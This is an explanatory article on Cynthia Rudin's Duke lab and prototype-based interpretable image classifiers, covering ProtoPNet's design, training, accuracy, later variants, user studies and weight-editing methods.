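# Cynthia Rudin's Lab on Interpretable Deep Learning: ProtoPNet and Concept Whitening

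## Why Rudin's lab builds interpretable networks

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, directs the Interpretable Machine Learning Lab at Duke University. Machine learning means fitting a formula, called a model, to past examples so that it can predict new cases. A model can be short enough to fit on an index card or contain millions of fitted numbers. It is a black box if people cannot follow how it turns input into output, either because the formula is too complicated or because its owner keeps it secret. Rudin's lab builds models that are interpretable by design, meaning that the model's own computation serves as its explanation. Two of its methods apply this idea to neural networks that recognise images. ProtoPNet classifies a picture by comparing parts of it with parts of training pictures, and concept whitening makes chosen directions inside a network stand for named human concepts.

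Rudin came to interpretability through her work on New York City's power grid. Starting in 2007, she tried to predict manhole fires and explosions from data that included dispatchers' trouble tickets and cable records from the 1880s. In an August 2026 interview with AIhub, *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity*, she recalled that her first attempt, with a black box, was "a disaster" that recommended senseless repairs. She then switched to very simple models. The power engineers could read these, and their objections exposed errors in the data. Rudin wrote in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance on a fixed dataset, while interpreting the results and reprocessing the data brought significant gains.

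### From pixels to a class score

*This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018), the paper that introduced ProtoPNet, uses the example of identifying a clay-colored sparrow, a small North American songbird, from a photograph. The computer receives the photograph as a grid of 224 rows and 224 columns of pixels. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, which makes about 150,000 numbers in all, and no single number means much on its own.

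A standard image network passes this block through a stack of layers. Each layer slides small filters over the output of the layer before it, and each filter responds to some local pattern. Early layers pick up colours and textures, and later layers combine these into parts of objects. The grid becomes coarser from layer to layer, while the list of numbers at each position becomes longer. For the sparrow, the stack ends in a 7 by 7 grid with 128, 256 or 512 numbers at each position, depending on the version.

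The backbone is the standard network that does this work. Engineers usually take one already trained on a large collection of everyday photographs. Its output numbers are called features, and the space of all possible feature values is the latent space, where each image or image part is a point. The list of numbers at one grid position is a latent patch. Each of the 49 latent patches corresponds to a region of the photograph, so one may cover the sparrow's head and another its wing, though the area around a region also influences the patch's numbers.

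An ordinary classifier then computes a score for each class as a weighted sum of the features. The standard bird dataset has 200 species, so the sparrow photograph receives 200 scores. A final step, the softmax, turns these scores into probabilities that add up to one, and the classifier picks the species with the highest probability.

Anyone with access to the network can print out every number it computes, but the numbers have no agreed meaning, so a right answer can rest on a bad reason. Zhi Chen, then a doctoral student in the lab, told Duke Today (2020) that networks "often leverage information we don't want them to". Rudin cites a network for chest X-rays that picked up on the word "portable" in the image, which identified the type of X-ray machine and had nothing to do with the patient's lungs.

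### The argument against explaining afterwards

The usual approach is to leave the network unchanged and use a separate method to explain its decisions afterwards, which is called post-hoc explanation. Rudin thinks this is the wrong approach wherever a decision can seriously harm someone, as in medicine or criminal justice.

Rudin's first point is that an explanation simpler than the original model must, almost by definition, differ from it somewhere. If the explanation matched the original computation everywhere, it would be the model, and nobody would need the original. If it agrees with the black box in 90% of cases, it is wrong in the other 10%, and the user does not know whether a given case is one of them.

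Even if an approximation matched every output of the original model, it might not explain how the original works, because two formulas can compute the same outputs differently. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions. The news organisation ProPublica fitted its own model to COMPAS scores, found that this model depended on race, and concluded that COMPAS did too. But age and criminal history both correlate with race in the data, so an approximation can depend on race even if the original does not. It is still unclear whether COMPAS depends on race, because its formula is secret.

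A popular post-hoc explanation for images is the saliency map, which highlights the pixels that mattered for a prediction. Rudin objects mostly that the map leaves out why they mattered. On the sparrow photograph, a map might highlight the head without showing what about it favoured a clay-colored sparrow over the similar Brewer's sparrow. She prints two maps for one photograph of a dog, one as evidence for "Siberian husky" and the other for "transverse flute", and they look essentially the same. Such maps tend to highlight edges whatever the class, and researchers who show only the map for the correct label don't see the problem.

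In their survey *Interpretable Machine Learning*, Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021) compare a saliency map to an estate agent who says only that a house's price comes from its roof and backyard. A useful agent would show how the roof and backyard compare with those of similar houses. The survey adds that different saliency methods often give different maps of the same network, so it is unclear which map, if any, is right.

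A model that is interpretable by design avoids the mismatch because its explanation consists of the steps of its only computation. This makes the explanation faithful but doesn't guarantee that a person can understand it, which matters for image networks because the backbone remains as complicated as before. Rudin and colleagues accept that a person may be unable to follow the whole route from pixels to features. They require only that the person can check by eye whether the network has extracted a particular feature, and only experiments with people can show how well that works. An interpretable model can also be a poor one. In Rudin and colleagues' account, interpretability lets users decide whether to trust a model, and they may well decide not to.

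### The accuracy objection

Many researchers assume that interpretable models predict badly, which would weaken the case for using them if it were true. In 2016 the American defence research agency DARPA illustrated this assumption with a chart that showed accuracy falling as explainability rises. Rudin points out that the chart was not based on data and had no units on its axes.

Her counterexamples are strong. COMPAS requires more than 130 factors, but a model of three if-then rules using only age, sex and number of past offences had similar error rates on records from Broward County, Florida. Rudin, Barnett and colleagues report in their lecture slides *Interpretable Machine Learning* that a credit-scoring decision tree with seven endpoints reached 72% accuracy, compared with 73% for the best black box.

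Both examples use tabular data, in which each column (age, prior arrests) means something by itself. The data are also noisy, since two people with identical records can behave differently. In *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023) describe how noise makes it more likely that a simple model will perform about as well as complex ones. Noisier data, together with the way analysts normally train models, increase the share of candidate models that perform about equally well. When many different models perform about equally well, some of them are likely to be simple.

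Photographs are different because a photograph that contains a chair always contains a chair, so the label has no randomness for a complex model to fit. Rudin (2025) makes this distinction in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* and says that enormously complex neural networks dominate computer vision. Donnelly, McTavish and colleagues (2025), from her lab, write in *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* that deep networks offer "far superior performance to traditional interpretable models" on images.

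So the theory that covers loan decisions guarantees nothing about identifying birds in images. For images, Rudin needs a separate claim, that engineers can constrain a deep network's form to make its reasoning readable with little or no loss of accuracy. In 2018 she described the lab's prototype networks as "approximately as accurate" as the black boxes they came from. The 2021 survey made the stronger claim that many such techniques do not sacrifice accuracy at all. The mathematics of noise does not guarantee this, so it has to be measured for each network. The claim that networks can be made readable in this way explains why the lab redesigns deep networks for images instead of trying to replace them with short rules.

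### Where black boxes are acceptable

In the August 2026 interview with AIhub, Rudin called black boxes generally fine where errors matter little, as in advertising or labelling dogs on Facebook. She also accepts them where a person can check and correct the output, such as organ outlines that software draws on a medical scan. For high-stakes decisions, she floated a possible legal rule in 2018 that nobody should deploy a black box if an interpretable model performs equally well. She saw a commercial obstacle, since a company that charges for each prediction has little reason to publish a formula that customers could use for free.

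Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are a harder case. "We currently have no idea how to make large language models interpretable", Rudin told AIhub, "because we don't know what interpretability means for them". Her whole programme depends on defining interpretability for a particular field and building that definition into the model as a constraint. For tabular data, the definition is often sparsity, the use of few variables. Sparsity makes no sense for photographs, because a classifier that used only a few pixels would be no easier to understand.

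The lab based its definition of interpretability for images on the way people explain their own judgements about them. An ornithologist points to a sparrow's head and wing bars and says that they look like those of a typical clay-colored sparrow. Chen and colleagues also give the example of radiologists, who compare a suspected tumour with typical tumour images.

### From typical cases to prototype networks

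This kind of reasoning, which solves a new problem using similar old ones, is called case-based reasoning, and Rudin was working on it before she applied it to deep networks. *The Bayesian Case Model* (Kim, Rudin and Shah, 2015) begins with studies of the fire service, where skilled decision makers match a new situation to a typical one for which they know what usually works. The model sorts unlabelled observations into clusters and describes each cluster by a prototype, which is a real observation from the data, and by the few features that matter for that cluster.

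For an important feature, the model gives the prototype's value 1 + *c* times the prior weight of any other value, where *c* is a constant that the analyst sets. For an unimportant feature, all values have equal weight. In a toy dataset of cartoon faces, *c* was 50. A cluster with a green square face as its prototype, and colour and shape as its important features, would then consist mostly of green square faces with varying eyes and mouths. One observation can also draw on several prototypes, much as a recipe for strawberry cheesecake takes its sauce from strawberry pancakes and the rest from plain cheesecake.

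Kim and colleagues compared their model with latent Dirichlet allocation, a standard method that describes clusters by tables of probabilities. Their model's accuracy was comparable or better. In a task that required understanding the clusters, people did significantly better with prototypes and important features than with the tables. This is direct evidence that examples help people, though it comes from data whose features already had meanings.

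Comparing two images pixel by pixel can fail completely if the sparrow in one sits slightly further to the left. *Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2017) therefore moved the comparison into latent space. Its network for handwritten digits has an encoder, which compresses the 784 pixels of an image to 40 numbers, and a decoder, which turns 40 such numbers back into an image. The network also learns 15 prototypes, each a point in the latent space. It computes the squared distance from the encoded digit to every prototype, and weighted sums of these distances give the class scores. A user can view any prototype as an image by running it through the decoder.

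Training minimises four quantities together: the classification error, the error in reconstructing images, and two averages that keep the prototypes close to real data. For *m* prototypes *p* and *n* training images *x*, with encoder *f*, the two averages are

$$R_1=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\min_i\|p_j-f(x_i)\|^2,\qquad R_2=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min_j\|f(x_i)-p_j\|^2.$$

A small *R*₁ means that every prototype lies near some training image, so its decoded picture should look like a real digit. A small *R*₂ means that every training image has a prototype nearby. The network classified 99.22% of test digits correctly, compared with 99.23% for an ordinary network without the prototypes and the decoder. Li and colleagues say only that accuracy did not suffer "at least not in this case", and their caution is fair because these digits are easy to classify.

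Chen and colleagues report that the design's decoder failed to produce realistic prototypes when trained on natural images. An exact account of a decision is of little use if it refers to pictures that nobody can recognise. The prototypes also represented whole images, whereas an ornithologist compares individual parts of birds, such as their heads. ProtoPNet drops the decoder, ties each prototype to a patch of a training photograph and compares parts of images.

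### Two aims

ProtoPNet is meant to explain a whole decision by comparison with earlier cases, such as identifying a bird as a clay-colored sparrow because its head and wing bars look like ones it has seen before. Concept whitening, which Zhi Chen, Yijie Bei and Rudin introduced in 2020, aims only to make one layer readable. In an ordinary network, a single unit may respond to unrelated things. Rudin and colleagues show one that reacts strongly to both dining tables and Greek-style buildings. If each concept had its own axis in the latent space, a person could read off which concepts the network had found in an image.

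In the 2021 survey, Rudin and colleagues concede that the stage from concepts to answer often still remains a black box, and that methods of this type make at most one layer readable. ProtoPNet has nearly the opposite limitation. Users can inspect its final sum, but a prototype has a picture but no name, so a user who sees one sparrow's head matched with another must work out whether the colour, the stripes or the beak made them alike.

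## Building and training a prototype network

ProtoPNet keeps a standard backbone and replaces its classifier with two layers that a person can interpret. A prototype layer measures how closely the latent patches of a photograph match stored parts of training photographs, and a final layer adds up the matches to give each species a score. Training requires a species label for each photograph but no annotations of parts such as the head or wing.

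### From latent patches to a class score

Chen and colleagues tried six backbones from the VGG, ResNet and DenseNet families, all pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. On top of each backbone they added two small layers that recombine the numbers at each grid position and map them to values between 0 and 1. The output is the 7 by 7 grid of latent patches.

A prototype is a list of numbers as long as one latent patch, so the network can measure the distance between the two. Each of the 200 species has ten prototypes, which makes 2,000 in all. The similarity score of an image for a prototype *p* is

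$$s=\max_{z}\,\log\frac{d(z)^2+1}{d(z)^2+\varepsilon},\qquad d(z)=\|z-p\|,$$

where *z* runs over the image's 49 latent patches and ε is a small constant that keeps the score finite when the match is perfect. The score is log 2, or about 0.69, at a distance of 1, and it approaches 0 for patches that are far away. Because the network keeps only the best match, a head can score equally well in any corner of the photograph.

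In Chen and colleagues' sparrow example, the best-matching patch scores 3.954 for a prototype of a clay-colored sparrow's head and 1.447 for a prototype of a Brewer's sparrow's head. If ε is small enough to ignore, the formula rearranges to *d*² ≈ 1/(*e*ˢ − 1), which gives squared distances of about 0.02 and 0.31. The bird's head is therefore about four times as far from the Brewer's sparrow prototype as from the clay-colored one. The logarithm gives extra weight to very close matches, so halving a squared distance of 0.02 adds about 0.68 to the score, while halving one of 2 adds only 0.29.

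The final layer multiplies each similarity score by a weight and adds up the results for each species. A photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker, for example, scored 6.499 on one of that species' head prototypes and 4.392 on a wing prototype. With weights of 1, these two matches would add almost 11 points to the woodpecker's total. The totals then pass through a softmax, as in an ordinary classifier. A user can follow the whole calculation, with a picture beside each similarity score.

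### Three training stages

Training starts with stochastic gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the network's numbers in small steps that reduce a cost. Chen and colleagues adjust the backbone and the prototypes together in this stage. The cost includes the usual penalty for wrong classifications plus λ₁ Clst + λ₂ Sep, where λ₁ and λ₂ are constants that the engineer chooses. For *n* training images, with *P* standing for the prototypes of image *i*'s own species,

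$$\mathrm{Clst}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min_{p\in P}\min_{z}\|z-p\|^2,\qquad \mathrm{Sep}=-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min_{p\notin P}\min_{z}\|z-p\|^2.$$

The cluster cost, Clst, is small when every image has at least one latent patch near a prototype of its own species. The separation cost, Sep, has a minus sign, so minimizing it moves patches away from the prototypes of other species. Together, the two costs favor prototypes that are typical of one species and absent from the others. A prototype for "has a beak" wouldn't help tell species apart, since every bird would match it.

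The final layer stays fixed during this stage. Each prototype has a weight of 1 for its own species and −0.5 for every other species. If a patch from a sparrow image moves too close to a woodpecker prototype, the sparrow score drops and the classification penalty rises.

The next stage is projection, which replaces each prototype with the nearest latent patch from a training image of the same species. Until then, a prototype is a point in latent space that may not correspond to any real image. To display a prototype, Chen and colleagues enlarge its 7 by 7 similarity map to the size of the training image its patch came from, then crop the smallest rectangle containing the top 5% of values. This rectangle is only an estimate of what the prototype responds to, so researchers have to test it separately.

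In the last stage, the backbone and the prototypes stay fixed while the final layer's weights change. A penalty on the size of the weights between each prototype and the species it does not belong to pushes those weights from −0.5 towards 0. Without it, the network could favour one species because the bird lacks the features of another, which is a poor explanation. The optimisation problem in this stage is convex, so the search cannot get stuck in a false minimum. Engineers can repeat the three stages several times.

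### How far the projection theorem reaches

Projection moves the prototypes after the network has learned to use them, so it could change predictions. Chen and colleagues proved a theorem that limits the damage for images that the network classified correctly beforehand. With *m*′ prototypes per species and a number δ between 0 and 1 that describes how far the prototypes may move, the correct species can lose at most

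$$\Delta_{\max}=m'\log\big((1+\delta)(2-\delta)\big)$$

points, and any other species can gain at most the same amount. If the top two scores differ by at least 2Δ_max, the prediction stays the same.

This margin is large. The product (1+δ)(2−δ) lies between 2 and 2.25, so with ten prototypes per species the top two scores must differ by at least 13.9 points, an average lead of about 1.4 on each of the winner's ten prototypes. The sparrow's head has a lead of 2.5, so a clear-cut image could meet the condition. Projection is most likely to affect images with two close candidates, which could not meet it. The bound is also loose, because the required gap is still 13.9 even as δ and the permitted movement approach 0.

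The theorem also requires every prototype of the correct species to already have an image patch within a distance of 1. If δ is 0.5, prototypes of the wrong species may move by at most 18% of their distance to the image's nearest patch. The theorem assumes weights of 1 for a species' own prototypes and 0 for all others, but the other weights are still −0.5 during the first projection. Each species' score therefore also depends on the 1,990 prototypes of other species, which the bound does not account for. The theorem gives a reason to expect small movements to be harmless, but an engineer still has to measure accuracy before and after projection.

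### Accuracy in 2019

Chen and colleagues compared each ProtoPNet with the same backbone without prototypes, training both on the same photographs, cropped to the bird. The figures are the percentage of test images classified correctly, averaged over three runs.

| Backbone | ProtoPNet | Black box |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 76.1 | 74.6 |
| VGG-19 | 78.0 | 75.1 |
| ResNet-34 | 79.2 | 82.3 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.0 | 81.5 |
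| DenseNet-121 | 80.2 | 80.5 |
| DenseNet-161 | 80.1 | 82.2 |

ProtoPNet did better on the two VGG backbones and worse on the other four, by at most 3.5 points. This fits Rudin's cautious 2018 wording better than the stronger claim in the 2021 survey.

Summing the class scores of three ProtoPNets with different backbones raised accuracy to 84.8%, close to the 85.1% of a strong black box called B-CNN. The combined model still classifies by adding up prototype scores, but it has three times as many prototypes to read. On uncropped photographs, three separate networks reached 72.7% to 75.7%, and their combination reached 80.8%. The most accurate competing model in the comparison, which highlights bird parts but has no prototypes, reached 86.5%.

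On Stanford Cars, a dataset of 196 car models, ProtoPNet came within 3 percentage points of the accuracy of the corresponding black-box networks. Three ProtoPNets combined reached 91.4%, while the leading deep networks in the comparison scored between 91.3% and 92.8%.

### Choices in later designs

Later researchers kept the general plan but changed components such as the similarity measure. TesNet, a prototype network from 2021, replaced ProtoPNet's distance with cosine similarity, and several later designs did the same. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two lists of numbers, so it compares their directions and ignores their lengths. It equals 1 when the directions agree and 0 when they are at right angles.

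Another choice is the shape of a prototype. A bird's head and wing shift relative to each other when the bird turns, and a rigid rectangular prototype cannot follow them. Donnelly, Barnett and Chen (2021), in *Deformable ProtoPNet*, built each prototype from four or nine small parts that can move separately. A small function predicts from the image's features how far to shift each part from its usual place. The prototype's score is the sum of the matches at the shifted positions. Training includes a penalty that pushes the parts of a species' prototypes towards right angles with one another, because otherwise several parts tended to learn the same thing. Projection ties all parts of a prototype to the same training photograph.

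Letting the prototype parts move added little accuracy on uncropped birds with a ResNet-50 backbone. Four-part prototypes reached 86.4% with or without movement, and nine-part prototypes reached 86.1% with it and 85.9% without. The largest gain was on VGG-16, where movement raised the accuracy of nine-part prototypes from 67.9% to 73.8%. Donnelly and colleagues also observed that the model sometimes matched parts with different meanings.

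A builder can also illustrate each prototype with several pictures, since a single one doesn't make clear which feature matters. *This Looks Like Those* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) therefore makes each prototype a ball in latent space instead of a point. Every training patch inside the ball gets the same similarity score, so any of them can illustrate the prototype. The method, ProtoConcepts, needs no projection. An extra loss term pulls several prototypes of the correct species towards each image, and another keeps the balls small.

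Seeing several pictures for a prototype can correct a first impression of what it represents. In one network, a prototype that seemed to match the red throat of a male ruby-throated hummingbird turned out to cover the grey head and its transition to the body more broadly. Accuracy on cropped bird images stayed close to ProtoPNet's, at 77.9% against 78.0% with VGG-19 and 80.7% against 80.1% with DenseNet-161. But the radius of the balls that represent the prototypes matters. In a version with 202 prototypes, a starting radius that was slightly too small left only about 61 balls with any training patch inside, and removing the empty ones cut accuracy from 85.4% to 81.5%.

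Ma and colleagues also tested whether people could follow the explanations. Online participants saw a bird photograph with the prototype comparisons for the model's two most probable species, but without the probabilities, and had to say which species the model had chosen. They were right 62.1% of the time with ProtoConcepts and 51.5% with ProtoPNet, where guessing would give 50%. The extra pictures in ProtoConcepts clearly helped. It is troubling, though, that ProtoPNet's explanations gave these participants no detectable help in identifying the model's choice.

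The backbone can also be a vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and lets every patch draw on information from all the others. Ma, Donnelly and colleagues (2024) built ProtoViT on such backbones in *Interpretable Image Classification with Adaptive Prototype-based Vision Transformers*. Each prototype has up to four sub-prototypes. The network finds the best match between any sub-prototype and any image patch, sets both aside, and repeats the search among nearby patches until every sub-prototype is matched. Training then removes sub-prototypes that do not resemble the others in their prototype.

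An earlier transformer model, ProtoPFormer, had dropped projection because it reduced accuracy. Ma and colleagues kept it in ProtoViT, arguing that without projection or something like the balls of ProtoConcepts, the nearest training patch could be arbitrarily far from the prototype it is supposed to illustrate. On cropped birds, ProtoViT reached 85.4% accuracy with the DeiT-Small backbone, compared with 84.3% for the black box. The black box's figure came from the ProtoPFormer paper, and a better-trained black box might have beaten ProtoViT. Janusz, Wróbel and colleagues (2026), in *ProtoQuant*, list 86.9% for a DeiT-Small black box.

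### How much of the progress came from tuning

Each new design came with its own training settings, so it was hard to tell whether the design or the settings had caused the gains. In *This Looks Better than That*, Willard, Mokel and colleagues (2024) rebuilt the main variants in a common framework called ProtoPNeXt and gave each the same amount of computation. They used an automatic search to choose settings such as the learning rate and the number of prototypes per species.

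Cosine similarity outperformed ProtoPNet's original distance on all six backbones. Even the first settings the search tried with cosine similarity beat the best it found with the original distance. With ResNet-50 on uncropped birds, the original rigid prototypes with cosine similarity reached 87.0% accuracy, compared with 81.1% for the earlier ProtoPNet and 86.4% for Deformable ProtoPNet. Prototypes with movable parts did no better in the same framework, at 86.8%. Much of the reported progress therefore seems to come from cosine similarity and careful tuning.

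The 87.0% slightly overstates the network's accuracy because Willard and colleagues chose that network by its accuracy on the test images. When they chose by accuracy on images held back from training, the figure was 86.4%. The network also benefited from a ResNet-50 backbone pretrained on iNaturalist, a collection of photographs of wild plants and animals. In Donnelly and colleagues' experiments, the same kind of prototype network reached 86.4% with this backbone but only 79.6% with the larger ResNet-152, pretrained on ImageNet. That gap is bigger than the effect of most changes to the prototypes. Willard and colleagues list a black-box ResNet-50 at 78.7%, but they describe no similar tuning for it, so the comparison does not show that prototypes improve accuracy.

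They also used the search to look for more readable prototypes, which they measured in three ways. Consistency is how often a prototype responds to the same part of the bird in different photographs. Stability is how little its response changes when someone adds random noise to the image. Sparsity is high when the model has few prototypes for a user to examine. For *K* classes, *P* prototypes that each cover *a* latent patches, and a grid of *G* latent patches, it is

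$$\text{sparsity}=\frac{K+K/G}{P+Pa/G}.$$

If every prototype covers one latent patch, this reduces to *K*/*P*. The original ProtoPNet, with ten prototypes per species, would score 0.1.

The prototype score is the average of the three measures, and the search maximised this score multiplied by accuracy. For ResNet-50 with rigid prototypes, the prototype score rose from 67.6 to 81.4 out of 100, while accuracy fell by 0.2 points to 86.2%. The resulting network had 253 prototypes for 200 species. This is encouraging because it suggests that equally accurate networks can differ greatly in how orderly their prototypes are, and that a builder can select for order while losing little accuracy. But a third of the score depends on having few prototypes, and the test involved no human participants. Willard and colleagues acknowledge that their optimisation is only as good as these measures of interpretability.

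### Prototype networks in 2026

ProtoQuant, which Janusz and colleagues published in February 2026, simplifies the training. It leaves the backbone unchanged and first learns a codebook, a list of typical latent patches, without using class labels. It then learns how much each entry counts towards each class, allowing no negative weights. With a ConvNeXt-Tiny backbone, it reached 87.6% accuracy on birds, compared with 88.4% for the black box, and 92.6% on cars, compared with 92.4%.

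It also works on ImageNet, with its 1,000 everyday categories, where earlier prototype networks struggled. It reached 77.9% accuracy with a ResNet-50 backbone, 3 points below the black box, and 82.9% with the larger ConvNeXt-Large, 1.3 points below. When Janusz and colleagues made small changes to bird images, its accuracy fell by 1.7 points and ProtoPNet's fell by 8.2, though the two had different backbones.

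These gains come with a loss of readability. The full bird model draws on many codebook entries for each species, and limiting it to ten per species cut its accuracy from 87.8% to 67.2%. Further training brought a ten-entry version back to 86.1%. Training also pulls each codebook entry towards the middle of a group of similar patches, so unlike a projected prototype, it need not coincide with any one of them. The pictures that illustrate it are only its nearest neighbours.

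*OPAL* (Carretero, Angulo and colleagues, 2026) fixes the prototypes before training starts. It gives each species five axes of its own as prototypes, all at right angles to one another, and trains the backbone to respond along the axes of the correct species. At each grid position the axes compete, so one image region cannot count fully towards several prototypes. This lets the whole network train in one stage with only the usual classification loss. OPAL has no projection step, and a user sees the image regions that respond most strongly to each axis.

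On cropped bird images, OPAL reached 85.6% accuracy with ConvNeXt-Tiny, compared with 84.2% for the black box and 79.2% for ProtoPNet, which used an older backbone. Janusz and colleagues reported 88.4% for a ConvNeXt-Tiny black box, which suggests that the 84.2% baseline was weak. Carretero and colleagues' own results also suggest this, since their larger ConvNeXt-Small and ConvNeXt-Base black boxes did worse than ConvNeXt-Tiny, at 81.7% and 82.1%. On ImageNet, OPAL scored 0.6 percentage points below its black box.

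Carretero and colleagues also compared prototype quality on the bird dataset, the only one of their five main datasets with labelled body parts. The original ProtoPNet scored 28.3 out of 100 for consistency and 56.7 for stability, while OPAL scored 50.5 and 75.9. LucidPPN had the highest consistency, 71.2, but it relies on a separate model to find the parts of the bird. So even in the newer networks, a prototype with a picture of a head may respond to a different part of the next bird.

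## Testing and correcting a prototype network

A prototype network's explanations help a user only if patches that are close together in latent space also look alike to a person. Training does not require this, because the backbone can separate the species by any pattern in the pixels, including ones people cannot see.

### Likeness to the network and likeness to the eye

Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) argue in *This Looks Like That... Does it?* that the explanations make sense only if patches the network scores as similar also look similar to a person, and patches that look similar to a person also receive a high similarity score. They trained ProtoPNets on the standard bird photographs and found that both conditions can fail.

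In their first experiment, they added noise to photographs that was too faint for a person to notice but moved a chosen prototype's best match to another place. In one test photograph, a prototype of a bird's head matched the bird's head before the noise was added and its stomach afterward, with an even higher score. The network still named the right species, so checking its accuracy would not have revealed the problem. On 200 correctly classified photographs, the noise could move the match of at least one of the five best-matching prototypes in 99.5% of cases with a ResNet-18 backbone and in 93% with ResNet-34.

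The second experiment used ordinary image compression instead of specially designed noise. Hoffmann and colleagues picked half of the 200 species and heavily compressed their photographs as JPEGs, a format that discards fine detail to save space. A dataset could acquire such a difference by accident if its pictures came from two sources. The networks correctly classified 80% to 82% of test photographs compressed in the same way as the training photographs, but only 45% to 50% of the originals. They had evidently learned to use traces of compression to recognise species. The explanations did not reveal this. They showed one patch of a bird beside another with a high similarity score, but the score fell sharply for a clean copy that looked almost the same to a person.

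In both experiments the explanation is still faithful in Rudin's sense, because the network computed those scores and added them up. The mistake arises when a user looks at the two pictures and guesses why they matched.

Hoffmann and colleagues describe their paper as a call for caution and do not dispute that prototypes are generally useful. They find the first result unsurprising, since neural networks are known to be vulnerable to carefully designed noise, and consider the second more relevant in practice. They point out that anyone can see that a stomach is not a head, but a similar error in a medical scan would be much harder to notice.

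Their remedies worked only partly. Adversarial training, which trains the network on deliberately disturbed images, cut the success rate of the noise to 34% with ResNet-18 and 27% with ResNet-34. But it also cut accuracy on ordinary photographs by about 20 points, from 75.8% to 56.3% and from 79.6% to 58.8% respectively. For compression, the remedy was to compress a random half of the training images, regardless of species. This made the scores less erratic and kept accuracy on clean photographs within two points of normal. An engineer can use this remedy only against disturbances they have anticipated.

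A user could also ask which property of a patch the network responds to. Nauta, Jutte and colleagues (2020), in *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition*, answer this by altering a photograph's hue, saturation, contrast, shape or texture and measuring how far the similarity score drops. If a prototype scores *g*ₖ on training image *k* and *ĝ*ₖ after the alteration, the importance of the altered property is

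$$\phi=\frac{\sum_k g_k\,(g_k-\hat g_k)}{\sum_k g_k}.$$

The weights *g*ₖ make images count for more if they contain the feature. Without these weights, the many images that lack the feature would pull the average towards zero. Nauta and colleagues also tuned the five alterations to move images equally far in latent space on average, so that the importance scores are comparable.

In one ProtoPNet, a prototype showed webbed feet, but its similarity scores depended far more on hue than on shape, and the birds of other species that matched it best had red feet. Another prototype showed a red eye, but it responded to the dark and light stripes around the eye and gave high scores to black-eyed birds. Anyone who saw only the pictures would probably have misread both prototypes.

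The five properties are not fully separate, because smoothing away texture can also change a shape slightly. The method is also a post-hoc explanation, which prototype networks were meant to replace. They may still need one, though only for the step that compares two patches.

### How people judge the explanations

Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, asked paid online raters to judge several prototype networks trained on birds, cars and a small set of cats, dogs and their wild relatives. The raters found 65.5% of ProtoPNet's prototypes acceptable, meaning that the marked region showed a relevant part of the animal or car. But when they saw a prototype beside the patch it had matched, they judged only 40.4% of the pairs to be similar. TesNet did best on both tests, with 95.2% of its prototypes judged acceptable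 and 43.0% of its pairs judged similar.

In a third test, raters saw a network's ten best-matching prototypes for a photograph and guessed which class it had chosen. Raters were right 96% of the time for ProtoPNet. The task differed from the one in Ma and colleagues' test of ProtoConcepts, where the figure was 51.5%. Davoodi and colleagues showed each prototype's class number and relative score, so a rater could answer by tallying the numbers without comparing any pictures. They also left out photographs for which the top ten prototypes alone would have led to a different decision. Their results suggest that people can follow the network's final sum but often cannot see the similarities that go into it.

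Ten prototypes may also be too few to account for a decision. *Beyond L2* (Soria, Grastien and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to check this. No prototype outside the list can score higher than the lowest-scoring one on it. If the chosen class would win whatever the unlisted prototypes score within that limit, the list guarantees the decision. If not, the software adds the next prototype and checks again, so the number of prototypes an image will need isn't known in advance.

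Two evaluations from 2025 are cautious about prototype networks. In *This looks like what?*, Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues (2025) reviewed 53 papers and listed the gap between what people see as similar and what a network scores as similar among the unsolved problems. They also note that retraining the same model can produce different prototypes, and that researchers have not agreed on how to measure the quality of the explanations. They conclude that people are less likely to use these models than black boxes. In *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks*, Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller (2025) call such models "not yet reliable enough" for AI-assisted decisions. They base this judgement on earlier user studies, although their own contribution is a set of 22 automatic measures.

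### Editing a network without retraining it

Because the prototypes are visible, a user can spot a bad one, such as a prototype that matches the background. Correcting it is harder. Usually an engineer has to change the training and run it again, which can take days, and the new network may have new faults. ProtoPDebug, an earlier method, for example, retrains the network with a penalty on the prototypes that a user has rejected.

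Donnelly and colleagues (2025) instead compute many good networks in advance and let the user choose among them. These networks come from the Rashomon set, which contains all models of a given type that fit the data almost equally well. Computing this set for a whole deep network is infeasible, so their method, Proto-RSet, keeps the backbone and prototypes of one trained ProtoPNet and varies only the last layer. Each prototype counts only towards its own class, which leaves one weight per prototype.

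Fitting the last layer is a convex problem, as in ProtoPNet's own training, so an engineer can reliably find the best list of weights, *w*\*. For a list *w* close to *w*\*, the training loss is approximately

$$\ell(w)\approx \ell(w^*)+\tfrac12\,(w-w^*)^{T}H\,(w-w^*),$$

where the matrix *H* describes how steeply the loss curves upwards in each direction. Donnelly and colleagues accept every list of weights whose loss is at most a limit θ, usually 10% above the minimum. With this approximation, the acceptable lists fill an ellipsoid, a stretched ball with *w*\* at its centre. The ellipsoid is long in directions where the weights can change a lot without doing much harm. If two prototypes of a species respond to nearly the same patches, for example, one weight can grow while the other shrinks.

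To remove a prototype, the software sets its weight to zero. All lists of weights with a zero in that position form a plane, and the plane's intersection with the ellipsoid is a smaller ellipsoid. This contains all the acceptable models without the prototype, so the user can then remove another. The remaining weights change to compensate, and in one network, removing a prototype roughly doubled the weight of another. If the plane doesn't intersect the ellipsoid, every acceptable model uses the prototype, and the software warns the user.

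A user can also require a prototype to have at least a certain weight. This cuts off part of the ellipsoid and leaves a shape that is harder to work with, so the software handles these requirements after all removals. If no model meets every requirement, the software can add random patches from training images as new prototypes and recompute the set.

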